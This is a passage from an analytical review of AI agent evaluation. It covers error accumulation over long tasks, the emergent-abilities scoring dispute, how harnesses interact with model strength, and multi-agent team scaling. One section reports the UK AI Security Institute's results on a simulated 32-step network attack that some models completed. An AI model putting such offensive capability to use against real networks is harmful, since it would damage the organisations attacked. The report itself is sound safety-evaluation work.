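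Over long runs, the models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when either was the entire task, but mistakes accumulated when they also had to keep track of the sum. Multiplying the two separate accuracies would have given far too optimistic a prediction for the combined task. The way the experimenters divided the work also mattered, and no division was best for both model families. With the same total number of additions, Qwen3-32B did worse when the work came as many short turns, while a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did worst with turns of medium length.

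The formula can also underestimate success, because agents may correct their own mistakes (which the strict scoring of this experiment ignores) and because tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent's step accuracy is 0.99 on half of its tasks and 0.81 on the other half, for an average of 0.9. With the average as input, the formula predicts success on 3% of 32-step tasks. The true figure is 36%, and nearly all the successes come from the easier half.

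Adding numbers is much simpler than most work that people give to agents. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed runs on three more realistic tests and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that deciding whether a step in such a run was wrong is a matter of judgement. The running sum is better evidence about why the formula fails than about how long a real task an agent can complete.

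### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same multiplication was central to an earlier dispute about whether larger models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when they did clearly better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing, and only PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion parameters, succeeded.

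Some of their examples involve two components at once. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps improved its performance on mathematical word problems only after its training had used about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but made much larger ones better. Changing the scale used to measure performance would not remove this kind of interaction.

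However, the thresholds moved when other components changed. Other researchers soon got the benefit of instruction training in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. If so, the model size needed for an ability depends on what else has improved.

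In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) traced many of the jumps to the way researchers had scored the answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a test gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its expected score is then pᴸ, which is the chain formula with tokens in place of steps. For five-token answers, as p rises evenly through 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true score of 0.2% will get all of 100 questions wrong about four times in five, making the ability look absent.

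To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance jumped with size when they required exact answers of four or five digits, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers.

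Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at which BIG-Bench scoring methods produced jumps. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand appeared under two methods, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple choice gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, so on a question with four options, a rise in that probability from 24% to 26% can turn a zero into a one. When they scored the probabilities themselves, using a squared-error measure called the Brier score, the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared. They also produced jumps in image classifiers, where such jumps were not known, by giving credit only for getting several images right in a row.

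Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His claim is about the models themselves, not their scores. On the exact-match scale the whole is greater, because improving one token's accuracy raises the score more when the other tokens are already accurate. His paper states that large models may still have emergent abilities, even if some of the published ones were products of the analysis.

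Wei and colleagues had considered the same explanation. They noted that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that models assigned more probability to the right answers well before their scores moved. They still called it "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer, with no long string of tokens to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of multiple-choice tasks resolves part of that objection, but later work suggests that it doesn't resolve all of it.

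*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated the test on MMLU and C-Eval, two large collections of multiple-choice exam questions, using the Brier score and the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Neither measure has a cut-off, yet both began to improve noticeably only after the model's average error in predicting text during training fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under continuous measures, though in models far smaller than commercial ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that repeated training runs can fall into two separate groups even under a continuous score.

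*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a re-analysis of a public leaderboard that covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. The statistical method allowed for differences in architecture, but pooling models from many developers could still blur a jump that came at a different model size in each family.

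Scoring explains the apparent jumps well on exact-match tasks, which include much of the arithmetic that first made emergence famous. It explains them less well on exam questions, where improvement still seems to start at a particular level of training even with continuous scoring. From that level, however, a model's probability of answering correctly rises continuously, so the starting point may be a threshold but is not a discontinuity.

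### When partial credit is worth nothing

Someone who asks a system for an invoice total has little use for an answer with four of its five digits right. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objects to counting wrong tokens for this reason. On a word-unscrambling test, the token count poorly tracked the number of exact answers, which is probably what people care about. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on human preferences. A smooth measure may be better for studying how models learn, and an all-or-nothing score for deciding whether to buy a product.

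Which score matters to a user depends partly on what happens after a failure. Suppose a bookkeeping task takes a person an hour, in 20 equal steps. If an agent attempts it instead, the person spends ten minutes checking the result. If the check shows only whether the final balance is right, the person has to redo a failed task from the beginning. If it shows where the first mistake occurred, the person can take over from there.

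| Step accuracy | Tasks completed correctly | Average time if failures start again | Average time if the person can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 69 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 0.90 | 12% | 63 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 0.95 | 36% | 48 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 0.99 | 82% | 21 minutes | 16 minutes |

If a failed task has to be restarted, the agent wastes the person's time until its step accuracy passes about 91%. If the person can take over instead, the agent starts to save time at about 77%, and the benefit grows more gradually from there. Better measurement has lowered the quality the model needs to be useful. The same model could therefore seem to become useful suddenly in one office and improve slowly in another, depending on how easily people there can find its mistakes.

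The agent's errors in this example are harmless once someone finds them. If a mistake does damage of its own, such as a payment to the wrong account, the agent would have to be even more accurate before anyone gained from using it.

### Steps and completions in a 32-step exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published both partial and all-or-nothing results for the same task. Its exercise "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview's attempts got through an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6.

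Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, while the best result for completed attacks rose from none to three in ten. The number of completed attacks shows whether a model can carry such an attack through to the end, but it was still zero when models were already getting halfway.

The results fit the chain formula only loosely. If every step had the same chance of success, a 30% completion rate would imply a step accuracy of about 96.3%, and attempts would get through an average of 18 steps before their first failure. AISI observed an average of 22. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply an accuracy of about 95.3% and a completion rate of about 22%, but it completed none of its ten attempts. That is weak evidence against the formula, because ten attempts with a 22% chance of success would all fail about 9% of the time. One possible reason for the mismatch is that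 some steps are harder than others, so several attempts get stuck at the same places. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at the cap, so some attempts might have gone further with more tokens.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI says that estimates of what models can do may jump without the release of a new model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that some people had thought GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equal because they were looking at results from the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

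Ten attempts are too few to show how much the newer version had improved. If both versions had the same true success rate of about one half, a gap at least as large as three completions versus six would still appear about a quarter of the time. The completion on "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of progress, since it is a different exercise and earlier models had all failed it. Neither result shows what would happen on a defended network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the simulated company in "The Last Ones" had no active defences.

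## Do better tools and harnesses help strong models more than weak ones?

In the retry calculation above, the same perfect checker multiplied the strongest model's horizon by 100 and the weakest model's by 2.4. Results from experiments that test several models in several real harnesses are much less consistent. Stronger models gain the most from a better harness in some experiments and the least in others, and some comparisons find that the harness has little effect on success.

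### General questions

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require general assistants to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question. The baseline harness, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The planner-actor-rater harness divides the work between three roles, one of which reviews the answer. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Starace preregistered his predictions, one of which was that the most capable models would depend least on the harness.

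The table gives success rates at Level 2, the harder of the two levels. Some attempts by Claude models crashed. The main figures count these as failures, and the figures in brackets exclude them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
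| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace's headline result is that Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, scores 28 points higher with the planner-actor-rater harness than with ReAct. This figure excludes crashed attempts. The gain is 14 points if crashes count as failures, and also if the analysis keeps only the questions that every combination of model and harness completed at least once.

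The crashes came from an error code that Anthropic's servers returned and its published software could not read. They ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two more structured harnesses. Leaving those attempts out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That is probably too generous, because the crashes happened after the software had trimmed earlier tool calls from the model's input, which it does in long runs, and harder questions tend to need longer runs. If every crashed attempt had failed, the planner-actor-rater harness would have added 14 points for Opus, 10 for Sonnet and 11 for Haiku. If every one had succeeded, it would have added 31, 26 and 27. Opus gains the most in both cases, but only by three or four points, and each gain is uncertain by about eight points in either direction.

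Starace's regression, which measures success in log-odds and pools both levels, gives similar results. With crashes counted as failures, it shows no difference between Haiku's gain and Opus's. Without the crashes, the difference is barely significant (p = 0.049). Gemini and GPT-5.5, the two models that did best with ReAct, gained only 6 and 2 points from the planner-actor-rater harness. So the evidence that the strongest model gains most is weak and limited to one company's models.

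The planner-then-executor harness provides better evidence that harnesses and model strength are complements. Compared with ReAct, it lowered Haiku's success rate by 23 points at Level 1 and by 9 at Level 2, though the Level 2 confidence interval just includes zero. At Level 2, it raised the success rates of all four stronger models by 6 to 17 points, counting crashes as failures. Because the effect changes sign between Haiku and the stronger models, the interaction would remain on any scale used to measure success.

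However, ReAct also had a web browser instead of the other two harnesses' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. A reversal remains between the two harnesses that had identical tools. At Level 2, Haiku scored 20 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. One plausible reason is that the executor follows a plan that nobody reviews, so a model that plans badly cannot recover.

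Extra computation does not explain the gains. At Level 2, models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, 9 with planner-actor-rater and 6 with planner-then-executor, and they also wrote the most text with ReAct. But Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs, so a written planning step may have replaced thinking the models would normally do themselves. The gains could well be smaller with reasoning switched on.

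### Bug repair

Coding studies more often find that harnesses and models are substitutes. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and OpenCode, a full product with many built-in tools. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in each harness on the same 300 bug reports and similar requests from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, with at most 250 steps and six hours per task.

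With the weakest Qwen model, OpenCode solved 6 percentage points more tasks than mini-SWE-agent (18 tasks), and with the strongest it solved 2.7 points more (8 tasks). This 3.3-point narrowing could easily be chance. Its standard error would be about five points if the outcomes were independent, and is somewhat smaller because the tasks were the same.

Among the DeepSeek models, by contrast, OpenCode helped the intermediate ones most. It made little difference to DeepSeek-R1, the weakest, or to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, which scored 34.3% and 33.7% with the two harnesses, a difference of two tasks. Hu and colleagues call this a threshold effect. A model must be good enough to use a complex harness, but a still better model can solve many of the same tasks without it. If that is right, the model and harness start as complements and become substitutes as the model improves.

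Hu and colleagues also collected public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from Python projects with hidden tests that check whether each repair works. The gains over mini-SWE-agent shrink more clearly in these results as the Claude models improve.

| Harness | Model | Score with mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Odds multiply by | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
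| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 1.48 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 1.20 | 12% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 1.77 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 1.28 | 16% |
| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 1.54 | 22% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 1.42 | 21% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 1.31 | 17% |

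A stronger model leaves a harness fewer failures to fix, so the gain would shrink somewhat even if the harness worked equally well for every model. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, allow for this in different ways. If OpenHands had multiplied Claude 4 Sonnet's odds of success by 1.77, as it did for the older model, the gain would have been about 11.7 points instead of 5.5. Limited headroom therefore accounts for about two points of the eight-point fall. For the harness listed as "Tools", the share of failures removed hardly changes between the two Sonnet models, so limited headroom could explain most of the smaller gain there, depending on the scale used.

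The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking contrast on the same benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across six harnesses, a spread of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores across three open harnesses ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points.

Headroom alone would not shrink the spread that much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds rose by a factor of 2.3 from the worst harness to the best, and the same increase would have taken Opus from 73% to 86%. A more basic problem is that the two sets of harnesses differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest score came from a June 2024 version of SWE-agent, and no Opus model has a score for it. Only two harnesses appear in both sets. Scores on those two differ by 4.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 for Opus, so the narrowing disappears. Even those Opus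 scores come from different models, Opus 4 in one harness and Opus 4.5 in the other. Guo and colleagues warn that their table is not a controlled experiment, and it cannot show that newer models depend less on the harness.

They also list public results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where GPT-5.3 Codex scored from 64.7% to 78.4% depending on the harness. Submissions also differed in prompts and budgets, but a 14-point spread for a strong model suggests that harnesses still matter.

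*Harness-Bench* (2026) shows that the answer can depend on the pass mark. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and measured how much each model's results varied between harnesses. With a pass mark of 0.8, models with higher average scores varied less (correlation −0.73). When only full credit counted as a pass, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. A strong model may reach 0.8 in almost any harness but need a good one to get full credit.

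### Harnesses that do the work for the model

The clearest case of substitution involves models small enough to run on a laptop. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, built a harness for such models that doesn't let the model finish until the required files exist and pass tests. They compared it with three existing harnesses on 18 tasks per model, giving partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Harness | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion | 35 billion |
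|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| goose | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| OpenCode | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

(The table leaves out the third rival, which failed to run properly with the largest model.)

Replacing the smallest model with the largest raises the score by 0.88 in OpenCode and 0.12 in Mingbird. Headroom can't explain a difference of that size. If we treat the scores as success rates, Mingbird multiplies the odds of success by about 265 relative to OpenCode for the smallest model, and by less than 2 for the largest. But as model size increases, Mingbird's lead over goose falls from 0.55 to 0.07, then rises to 0.13 and 0.26. Wang and Huang make no claim about how the effect changes with size, because they tested one model per size and the models come from different families. They also wrote Mingbird and the tasks.

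With the smallest model, the rival harnesses usually stopped within two minutes, although they had at least 90. OpenCode used no tools in 21 of its 72 runs across the four models. Wang and Huang argue that a small model lacks knowledge of how to carry out a task, such as checking that a file exists before reporting it finished, and that a larger model supplies this itself. To isolate the effect of Mingbird's checks, they switched off five of the six that run when the model tries to finish. The smallest model's score on new tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.71. Adding a sentence that told the model to verify its work did not close the gap between Mingbird and the other harnesses. They switched off the checks only with the smallest model, so the test cannot show whether the checks would help a larger model less.

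In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote harnesses to help weaker ones answer questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. GPT-5.4-mini gained more than Gemini-3.5-flash, which was stronger without the harness. Most of the improvement came from moving the reasoning out of the model into ordinary program code and strictly controlling the answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the code could exploit regularities in how the questions were written, so part of the gain may not carry over to other questions.

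In that study, a better model was still useful for writing the harness. The harnesses improved steadily as the model writing them used more reasoning effort. Better models can therefore produce better harnesses, even where a better harness reduces the benefit of running a stronger model in it.

Intermediate DeepSeek models did better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, but a model with 2 billion parameters achieved almost nothing with OpenCode. Wang and Huang note that OpenCode's designers had large cloud models in mind. A harness like Mingbird takes over decisions that a weak model gets wrong, whereas OpenCode gives the model more tools and leaves it to decide how to use them. That would explain why only a fairly capable model benefits much from OpenCode.

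### Larger and less familiar coding tasks

Hu and colleagues tested the same ten models and two harnesses on two more benchmarks and found a different pattern. In ProgramBench, the agent has to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Only the latest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. In GitTaskBench, the agent has to use an existing code repository to solve a practical problem. OpenCode helped starting with Qwen3.6-Max in the Qwen family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the DeepSeek family.

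These turning points are the closest evidence here of a threshold in model quality, since the experiment covers five levels per family. However, the samples are small, with 70 tasks from ProgramBench and all 54 from GitTaskBench, where one task is worth almost two points. The turning points also differ between tasks, so they do not mark a general level of ability at which models can start to use a complex harness.

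Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out what produces such gains. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points for Qwen and 3.5 for DeepSeek. Helpers for particular jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Compressing the history to save space lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the agent lost requirements it needed later.

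All the parts together added 7.4 points for Qwen and 6.2 for DeepSeek, more than any single part. Hu and colleagues say that the parts can complement one another, but these results don't demonstrate a positive interaction. For Qwen, the separate gains from the two best parts sum to 10.5 points, and the complete version also contained parts that did harm. Learning which parts increase each other's gains would require testing them in pairs.

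Records of individual runs show how the extra structure changed Qwen's behavior. While rebuilding one program in mini-SWE-agent, Qwen queried the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. In the fuller harness, it made 43 queries and passed 68%. On another program, Qwen in mini-SWE-agent queried the original only 3 times before starting to write code, and passed 62%. In the fuller harness, it made 45 queries and passed 75%.

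### Comparisons that found little effect

METR usually measures models in its own general-purpose harnesses, and critics suspected that models would do much better in commercial coding products. In February 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct. It also tested GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

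METR gave each model the same number of tokens in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. Raising the limit to 32 million for Opus in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who watch and reply, which may have hurt their results in an automated test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also acknowledges that GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of the model, might use the Codex harness much better, but doubts that the time horizon would more than double.

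This comparison provides little evidence on whether strong models gain more, because the two models were tested in different harnesses. METR mentions preliminary results in which Opus did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If these results hold up, the better harness differs between these two strong models for reasons unrelated to which one is stronger.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which left one harness without a cap on turns, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. Eight points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the study could not rule out effects as large as several of those above.

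The number of tokens used per solved task varied much more, with one harness using up to 40 times as many as another. Someone paying for the tokens might therefore find one combination useful and another too expensive, even though their success rates are nearly equal. Each harness also had characteristic failures that appeared with both models, which suggests that those failures come from the harness.

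### When the harness changes which model wins

Several other studies find that the best model depends on the harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 model-harness combinations and found that the best harness for each model changed with the task. It used one run per task and did not match budgets, so some of its reversals may be noise.

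Even a true reversal in model rankings doesn't show whether stronger models gain more, because it may only reflect how well a particular model suits a particular harness. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of whether models follow banking rules, one Qwen model was the most compliant of four (93.6%) when a second step reviewed its answers, but the least compliant (82.1%) when it could reach the rules only through a search tool. Yet a test of whether the effect of the harness depended on the model, across all four models and five harnesses, was inconclusive (p = 0.07), even with 156 cases in each of the 20 combinations.

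A large harness effect also doesn't by itself show an interaction, in which the harness helps some models more than others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that a better harness added 8.5 to 13.0 points for the same model, while changing the model within the same harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5.0 points. The harness mattered more than the model there, but its gain differed between models by at most 4.5 points. *MedicalHarness* (2026) calculates a "harness share" of the variation in scores that combines the harness's average effect with its interaction with the model. A harness that helps every model equally could therefore have a high harness share, so the interaction has to be examined separately, as the paper also does.

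### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

The largest recent difference between harnesses has the same limitation. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own context management. The second harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can build on what it has already worked out about a game. That presumably matters a great deal when a player has to discover the rules by trial and error.

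Testing whether the second harness helps GPT-6 Astra more than a weaker model requires scores for both models in both harnesses. The 37-point difference covers only GPT-6 Astra. The earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the weaker harness, so only its score with OpenAI's context management is missing.

If GPT-5.6 Sol also gained 37 points, it would reach 45%, and there would be no interaction between model and harness in percentage points. A lower score would make them complements on that scale. In odds, the score that would show no interaction is about 98%, because GPT-6 Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% multiplied its odds nearly 600 times. A score of 70% would therefore make model and harness substitutes in points but complements in odds. The result is especially sensitive to the scale because GPT-6 Astra's final score was so close to 100%.

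### Why the results conflict

Limited headroom explains some of the narrowing on SWE-bench Verified, but not the results on SWE-bench Pro or GAIA. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage disappeared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though the model still failed two-thirds of the tasks with either harness. On GAIA, Gemini started at a fairly high 69% and still gained 17 points from the planner-then-executor harness. That was more than any weaker model gained, though this no longer holds if crashes are excluded.

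The type of task explains more. Hu and colleagues used the same models and harnesses on both kinds of task. The gains shrank with model strength on bug repair but appeared only in stronger models on the larger tasks. The GAIA results may show a similar pattern. With crashes excluded, the gap between the best and worst harness at Level 1 was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At the harder level, it was 26, 22 and 28. A strong model may need only a simple harness on an easy task but benefit from more structure on a hard one. However, ProgramBench and SWE-bench Pro differ in size, novelty and how fixed the procedure is, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences matters.

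Developers may also have trained newer models to do what harnesses used to do. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors as habits that developers increasingly build into the model. Hu and colleagues suggest that this has gone furthest in bug repair, which has had years of attention. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harness Engineering* that mini-SWE-agent, with roughly 100 lines of code, has reported results on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. Those results are self-reported and come from different models and dates. In the banking study, the choice of harness significantly affected DeepSeek V4 Flash but made no detectable difference to its successor, V4.1 Flash. This fits the same explanation, although it is only one pair of models.

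Training could also increase the benefit of a harness. A model tuned for its company's own harness may gain more from it than an untuned model would. METR left this possibility open by testing GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex. Comparing released models cannot separate these effects because the models differ in size, data and training. A cleaner experiment would train a copy of one model on agent tasks, then run both versions in a simple and a complex harness, on bug repair and on an unfamiliar kind of task. If training substitutes for the harness, the trained copy should gain less from the complex harness, and the difference should be largest on the kind of task it was trained for.

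## Does adding more agents produce a jump?

Most of the harnesses above ran one model in one working loop. A builder can also run several copies of a model as a team, each with its own instructions and its own record of the work. This changes the orchestration and usually multiplies the computation. Performance might jump once a team has enough members, or once the model is good enough to be a useful member. The largest controlled experiment suggests that teams instead lose their advantage as the single agent gets better.

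### Four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four arrangements:

- **Independent:** three agents attempt the task without contact, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator gives subtasks to three agents, checks their work and combines it, over as many as five rounds.
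- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The first release, in December 2025, covered 180 configurations, and a revision expanded it to 260. The revised experiment pairs each of the five systems with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight models on two more. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, followed in 2026.

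The table gives average success rates, with the benchmarks in order of how well a single agent did.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
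| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |

The paper's headline range of +80.8% to −70.0% measures relative change. In absolute terms, the centralized team gained 28 percentage points in finance, and the independent team lost 40 points on PlanCraft. The average relative change across all benchmarks and arrangements was −0.3%.

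Finance work divides among agents more easily than PlanCraft work. One agent can read a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. Dividing the task created messages to write and read but saved no work.

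Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But the teams took between 11 and 44 turns per task, compared with 7 for the single agent. The single agent also solved about five times as many tasks per thousand tokens as the hybrid team, although their success rates were nearly equal, so total tokens can't have been the same. Extra computation would normally favour the teams, so their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing and their gains in finance are less convincing.

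Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine for two Gemini models. Both improved at first, but performance didn't suddenly jump at any team size. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and then declined. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro already had diminishing returns beyond five agents in the centralized arrangement. Communication grew faster than team size. The formula the researchers fitted to their results predicts about 69 turns per task for six agents and 157 for ten.

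### A ceiling at 45%

In the experiment's best-known result, Kim and colleagues report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This doesn't mean that a model must reach 45% before teams start to help. Nor does a weak single agent guarantee that a team will do better. In the table, single agents scored below 45% on three benchmarks, but teams made a large difference only in finance. On WorkBench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, the decentralized team still did slightly better.

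Kim and colleagues propose that coordination always has some overhead, while a better agent leaves less room for improvement. Suppose a team solves 20% of the tasks that a single agent would fail, but loses 5 tasks in every 100 to garbled messages and wasted turns. If the single agent solves 35 tasks in 100, the team gains 13 and loses 5, for a net gain of 8. If the single agent solves 80, the team gains 4 and loses 5, for a net loss of 1. In this example, the team stops helping once the single agent solves 75% of tasks, though different loss rates would change that threshold. If this explanation is right, using a better model and using a team are substitutes for each other.

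The 45% figure comes from a regression on all 260 results, which has a small positive term for the number of agents (0.040) and a negative term for the interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's success rate (−0.236). The two terms cancel when the single agent's success rate is 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%.

This estimate is uncertain. The 95% interval for the positive term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the interaction were known exactly, the terms could cancel anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above. The interaction is statistically significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105) or for the number of effects tested (p = 0.084). Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding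 because the term for the single agent's success rate remains significant after both corrections. But that term is positive, so it shows only that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher, not that teams add less there.

They also checked the rule on 16 pairs of models and benchmarks, using bug repair and command-line tasks. The rule held in 15 of the 16 cases, meaning that the best of the four teams beat the single agent when that agent scored below 45% and failed to beat it when the agent scored 45% or more. The exception was GPT-5 on bug repair, which scored 65% alone and 70% in its best team. However, a builder has to choose an arrangement in advance, and taking the best of four noisy scores overstates the teams' performance. With the centralized team alone, the rule held in 12 of the 16 cases. All seven single agents at 45% or above did better than the team, but the team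 beat only five of the nine single agents below 45%.

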